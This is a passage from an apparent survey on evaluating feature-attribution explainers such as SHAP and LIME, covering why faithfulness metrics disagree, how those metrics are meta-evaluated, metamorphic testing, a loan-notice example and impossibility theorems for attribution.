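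Only 12 of the 23 best predictors in the first group described the AI's rule correctly, so predicting the AI well did not always mean knowing its rule. Asking people whether they understood was even less informative. Of those with the worst heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their group's predictions were close to guessing. Every group had some kind of heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the misplaced ones did harm or just didn't help.

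## When the tests disagree with one another

When a developer runs several of these tests on the same explanations, each test often ranks a different explanation highest. Some of the scores may be faulty, or they may measure different things, and the remedy depends on which is true.

### Reversed rankings

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, trained one network on CIFAR-10 and compared four explainers, including a version of SHAP, with an edge detector that ignores the network. They computed AOPC with the highest-ranked pixels deleted first, as is usual, and also with the lowest-ranked deleted first, where a low value is better. With the highest-ranked pixels deleted first, either gradient times input or SHAP did best, depending on whether the deleted pixels were replaced with the average colour or random colours. With the lowest-ranked deleted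 first, the edge detector and an explainer called deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input did worst.

They traced the reversal partly to two details. First, the edge detector gives low ranks to large areas of even colour, and painting over those areas with the average colour removes little information. Second, gradient times input and SHAP produce negative attributions, so their lowest-ranked pixels supposedly count against the class. Removing such pixels should raise the network's score, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the score could hardly rise on those. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, both explainers beat a random order.

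Each score's ranking of the explainers also varied from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings on every image and 0 for chance agreement, never exceeded 0.48. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The low agreement is weaker evidence against the scores than it looks, because one explainer may really be more faithful on some images and another on others.

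Another result suggests that the network contributes to the disagreement. For SHAP, the two versions of AOPC had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A high value is good in one version and bad in the other, so SHAP tended to do badly by one version on the images where it did well by the other. This is probably because the network's confidence collapses easily on some images whichever pixels are perturbed first, which raises both values. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that model, explainer and score are so "tightly coupled" that it is very hard to find the cause of the inconsistency. They were describing the blame problem, which Akhavan Rahnama named four years later, with the test as another possible cause.

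Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, found little agreement between three scores on tabular data. Even under a single score, the ranking could change with the number of features given noise. On a dataset of spam emails, they used PGI to compare four baselines for integrated gradients. One baseline scored best when the test added noise to at most 11 features, another from 12 to 41, and a third beyond that. At the number of features they had chosen for their main comparison, random attributions scored better than integrated gradients with one of the four baselines.

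The 2026 comparison by Pereira and colleagues shows the same disagreement between newer implementations. These are their averages for models with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) between 90% and 95%, on inputs that all the models classified correctly.

| Score | Better | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Single-feature removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | High | 0.13 | 0.28 | **0.82** |
| Selectivity | Low | 0.54 | 0.57 | **0.53** |
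| Average explanation sensitivity | Low | **0.18** | 1.36 | 0.64 |

The faithfulness estimate changes features and correlates the effects on the model's output with the attributions. Single-feature removal uses such effects as its attributions, so it scores high almost automatically, as Pereira and colleagues recognise. The three explainers score about the same on selectivity. LIME is the most stable and, by the faithfulness estimate, the least faithful, which Pereira and colleagues think may be due to the width of its neighbourhood. Kernel SHAP's poor stability may be mostly due to sampling noise, since it used only 200 samples per explanation and the datasets had 93 features on average.

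### Testing the scores

Researchers can check a faithfulness score's ranking of explainers against the correct ranking when they use hand-built networks such as AttributionLab's. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) wanted a check that also works on ordinary networks. In their opening example, two faithfulness scores rank three explainers of a digit classifier, and the plain gradient comes first by one score and last by the other.

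Their framework, MetaQuantus, produced the ratings of the scrambling tests in the previous section. It checks that a score stays about the same under minor disturbances that leave the model's prediction unchanged, and changes clearly under disruptive ones that randomise the input or the model's weights.

Hedström and colleagues distinguish validity from reliability. A score is valid if it measures what it should, which nobody can check without correct explanations to compare against. It is reliable if it gives consistent results, which anyone can check. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. MetaQuantus tests reliability, so it can show that a score is bad but not that it is good, and it cannot determine which of two reliable scores is right when they favour different explainers.

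A simpler control is to score random attributions. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, by Chan, Kong and Liang, uses this to define a metric's diagnosticity, which is how often a faithful explanation scores higher than a random one. This control should be easy to pass, but some published metrics fail it.

*Local Point-Wise Explanations of LambdaMART*, by Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and Boström, compares seven explainers and random attributions on LambdaMART, a model that ranks search results. No explainer ranked first on every score. On two of the three datasets, the random attributions ranked first on a score called Fidelity. The paper defines Fidelity as the squared error between the model's output and the sum of each attribution times its feature's value, but counts larger values as better. If smaller errors are counted as better, the random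 attributions rank last on both datasets, as they should.

The control also raises doubts about another score in the same paper. On a dataset from Microsoft's search engine, random attributions got an infidelity of 0.83, better than SHAP's 1.02 and LIME's 1.63. According to the paper's description, this version multiplies the attribution by the altered document instead of by the amount of the alteration. It is therefore a different measure from the infidelity of Yeh and colleagues, despite the shared name, and we can infer little about theirs from these results.

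Barr and colleagues used a finer control. They took the true attributions for a logistic regression, each feature's weight times its value, and swapped the explanations of a growing share of the inputs. A good score should get steadily worse as that share grows. The area under an ablation curve, which tracks the model's accuracy as features are removed in order of importance, worsened steadily, but PGI did not.

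PGI may have failed because, in a logistic regression, adding noise to a feature changes the log-odds by the noise times the feature's weight, whatever the feature's value is. Swapping explanations between inputs changes which input each set of top features belongs to but leaves the sets themselves unchanged, so the average PGI in log-odds should stay the same however many explanations Barr and colleagues swap. They used probabilities, so their results could drift, but not because PGI had detected the damage. PGI with this kind of noise tests whether an explanation finds features with large weights, which is not what the true attributions in this experiment measured.

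### Many models with similar accuracy

Varying the model while keeping the explainer and the test fixed shows how much the score depends on the model. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) came close to this design in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models of California house prices and 27 of wine quality.

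Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering. When nobody knows a program's correct output, testers check relations that should hold between its outputs. Spieker and colleagues checked five relations, and the table shows how often each one failed.

| What should hold | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top-ranked feature changes the output more than shifting the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
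| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both outputs the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own than the other model does | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| Features with almost no attribution have almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

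A random ranking would violate the relation in the top row half the time, so even a 26% violation rate is much better than chance. The explainers and the test were the same for both datasets, so the rise from 6% to between 20% and 26% must come from the data and the models. Spieker and colleagues point to the wine data's eleven correlated chemical features.

The rank correlation between the sizes of SHAP's attributions and the effects of shifting each feature ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 across the house-price models and from 0.20 to 0.35 across the wine models. Swapping one accurate model for another therefore changed the score far less than switching datasets did. However, all 16 house-price models used gradient boosting, while the wine models also included random forests, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the model type. To separate them, one could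 train the same kinds of model on versions of one dataset that differ only in how correlated the features are.

Even a clean estimate of the model's share would not show a fault in either the model or the explainer. For the linear model $f=x_1+5x_2$, with both features averaging zero, SHAP correctly gives the features values of 4 and 2.5 at the input (4, 0.5). Shifting each feature by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1 and 0.5, so the relation in the top row fails, but SHAP values are not meant to predict the effect of a further small shift. Spieker and colleagues accept that a violation doesn't necessarily mean the explainer has failed.

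They are less cautious about models with different top features. They suggest that these differences are often artifacts of the explainer, because they rarely matched differences in how the models responded. But this mismatch can occur even when both explanations are right. Suppose one model is $3x_1+2x_2$ and another is $x_1+1.5x_2$, and both features equal 1. The top feature is $x_1$ for the first model and $x_2$ for the second, yet the second model responds less to $x_2$ than the first does, 1.5 against 2. The high failure rates in that row are therefore hard to interpret. LIME also gave nearly all the wine models the same top feature, which may be because one feature dominates or because LIME hides differences between the models.

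Pereira and colleagues compared inputs that all three of their models classified correctly with inputs that all three got wrong. Selectivity was almost the same for both groups. The faithfulness estimate for LIME was usually lower on the wrong predictions, but for single-feature removal the estimate averaged at least 0.79 in every band of model accuracy. This fits the earlier point that an explanation can be faithful even when the model's prediction is wrong.

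### An incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues offer a general account of why scores disagree. They argue that everyone shares a requirement of faithfulness that is too vague to apply until someone fills in the details. They favor this over two other possibilities, that people have rival ideas of what faithfulness is and that the scores are imperfect measurements of one quantity.

Their argument starts with the three choices described earlier: which altered inputs to try, what the explanation claims about the model's response, and how to combine the results. They rewrote eight scores in this form, including AOPC, infidelity, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, PGI and PGU. Each rewritten score ranks explanations exactly as the original does. All eight compare an explanation with the model's outputs, so they share a standard of accuracy, but they check different claims. "These words matter"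 could mean that the prediction would fail without them or that they are enough to produce it, and a list of highlighted words doesn't show which is meant.

Shanklin and colleagues show that the tests can disagree even without measurement error. They construct a model with four on/off features, whose output never falls when a feature is switched on, and compare three explanations of one prediction. One explanation scores best on infidelity, another on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. Every output is known exactly, and the calculation involves no sampling or trained network.

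This account fits comprehensiveness and sufficiency very well, but it does not cover every score in this section. The Fidelity score, on which random attributions did best, looks like a plain mistake. Barr and colleagues also doubt the validity of one of their own three scores, which rates an explanation by how closely it resembles the other explanations. They point out that if most of the explanations are bad, this score will probably select a bad one.

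The formal conditions that Shanklin and colleagues set for a score do not exclude such mistakes either. Infidelity with its sign reversed, so that larger errors count as better, meets all of them because it uses only the model's outputs, depends on the explanation, and averages over altered inputs chosen in advance. Their further demand that someone justify the choices for a particular use does rule it out. A reasonable test of a score's validity is therefore whether someone can state a claim about the model that would be true if the explanation scored well. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each have such a claim, but reversed infidelity does not, and resemblance to other explanations supports only a claim about explainers.

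Measurement error also contributes to the disagreement. Replacing pixels with an average colour and replacing them with random colours are probably both rough ways to estimate what happens when a pixel's information is missing. When the two methods rank explainers differently, as they did for Tomsett and colleagues, at least one is a poor approximation.

### Two reasons for a rejected loan

The legal notice to rejected loan applicants shows how the choice of claim changes the answer. In the earlier example, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the applicant's log-odds of default only when both occur, and SHAP gives each of them 2. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5.

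Each notice has room for two reasons, so the lender has six possible notices. The table compares three of them on four scores, with the best value for each score in bold. None of the other three does better on any score.

| Notice | Total SHAP credit | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness | Effects of correcting each factor alone, added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | **5.5** | **4** | 5.5 | 5.5 |
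| Credit history and late payments | 5 | 6.5 | **7** | 7 |
| Credit history and credit use | 4 | 5.5 | 4 | **8** |

Each of the three notices is best by at least one defensible score, even though the model is a short formula and every number is exact. Correcting either of the two factors that SHAP's notice omits would divide the odds of default by about 55, while correcting late payments would divide them by about 20.

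Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed using Shapley values for these notices, and the bank has applied to patent the method. Shanklin and colleagues prove that picking the factors with the most Shapley credit is equivalent to maximising a version of faithfulness correlation, so the bank's procedure involves the same choices as a faithfulness test. They then ask whether the law supports those choices.

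A notice explains why the lender rejected an application instead of approving it, and an official example compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Both points favour a baseline close to the approval threshold. The bank's illustration instead uses a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every measure, so it can attribute a rejection to shortcomings that many successful applicants share. The bank's method would allow the closer baseline.

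The law gives much less guidance on joint effects. The official interpretation requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender considered, but it prescribes no single method and does not require the lender to explain how a factor hurt the applicant. Splitting the joint effect avoids counting it twice. The last column of the table counts it twice, since an applicant who corrected both credit history and credit use would gain 4, not 8. But one purpose of the notices is to help people improve their applications and find errors in their records, and splitting the effect works against that purpose here. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. Comprehensiveness seems the best guide for applicants who can correct everything on the notice, because it measures what they would gain by doing so.

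### What users can infer from an attribution

The applicant's question is about what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP, integrated gradients and similar explainers cannot reliably answer such questions without further assumptions. Their main theorem has four conditions:

- The explainer is complete, meaning that its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline.
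- The explainer is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of one-feature pieces, each feature gets what it would get if its piece were the whole model.
- The feature varies continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include enough functions made of straight segments, as neural networks of reasonable size do.

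Three models, each with one feature, show why the theorem holds. Each model's graph joins the outputs shown with straight lines and continues past 2 at the same slope. The input is 2 and the baseline is 0.

| Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Effect of raising the feature from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

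Completeness makes the attribution 1 in every row, so it doesn't show what raising the feature would do. Conversely, changing only the output at 0 changes the attribution but not the model's behaviour near 2. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because each feature's piece can have any of these shapes. The gradient at 2 is 0.5, 0 or −1, so it distinguishes the three models, but it predicts the effect only of changes small enough to stay on the same segment.

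Bilodeau and colleagues assume the user is choosing between two hypotheses, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". They judge any rule for reading attributions by how well it does on the least favourable model under each hypothesis, and show that no rule is sure to beat random guessing. They cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that certain entry requirements had no effect on the survival results. That inference is unsafe because a model can have the same output at the input and the baseline and still respond strongly to changes near the input.

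The theorem is about what users can infer from attribution methods that satisfy two particular requirements. It does not show that SHAP miscalculates anything, since the attributions in the table all divide the output correctly. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but it does not show that either.

Bilodeau and colleagues report that these explainers can fail on average, not only in the worst case, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. In the more encouraging metamorphic study, SHAP's top-ranked feature usually had a larger local effect than its bottom-ranked one. But the top and bottom features are the easiest pair to rank correctly, and an applicant cannot learn from a ranking by size whether to raise or lower a feature's value.

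*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions can fail on much simpler functions too, including some with only one group of correlated features, and proposes assigning credit to groups of features. In the larger-of-two model at (1,1), a group containing both features would get a score of 1. This score correctly predicts the effect of removing both features, but it isn't a prediction about removing either one alone.

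Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant changes. For the loan applicant, removing each of the four factors alone and then each pair takes ten runs. These runs would show the effect of correcting each factor, and that credit history and credit use together account for only 4. With 30 factors, the same procedure takes 465 runs, which is still practical, although testing every combination would take more than a billion. If the user cares about those changes, they are also the right ones for scoring an explainer. An explainer that does badly on them is unsuitable for that user, even if its attributions are correct by its own definition.

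Direct runs also have the problem of unfamiliar inputs. If a lender replaces a short credit history with a long one but leaves the applicant's age at 19, the lender learns what the model would return, but no real applicant could make that change.
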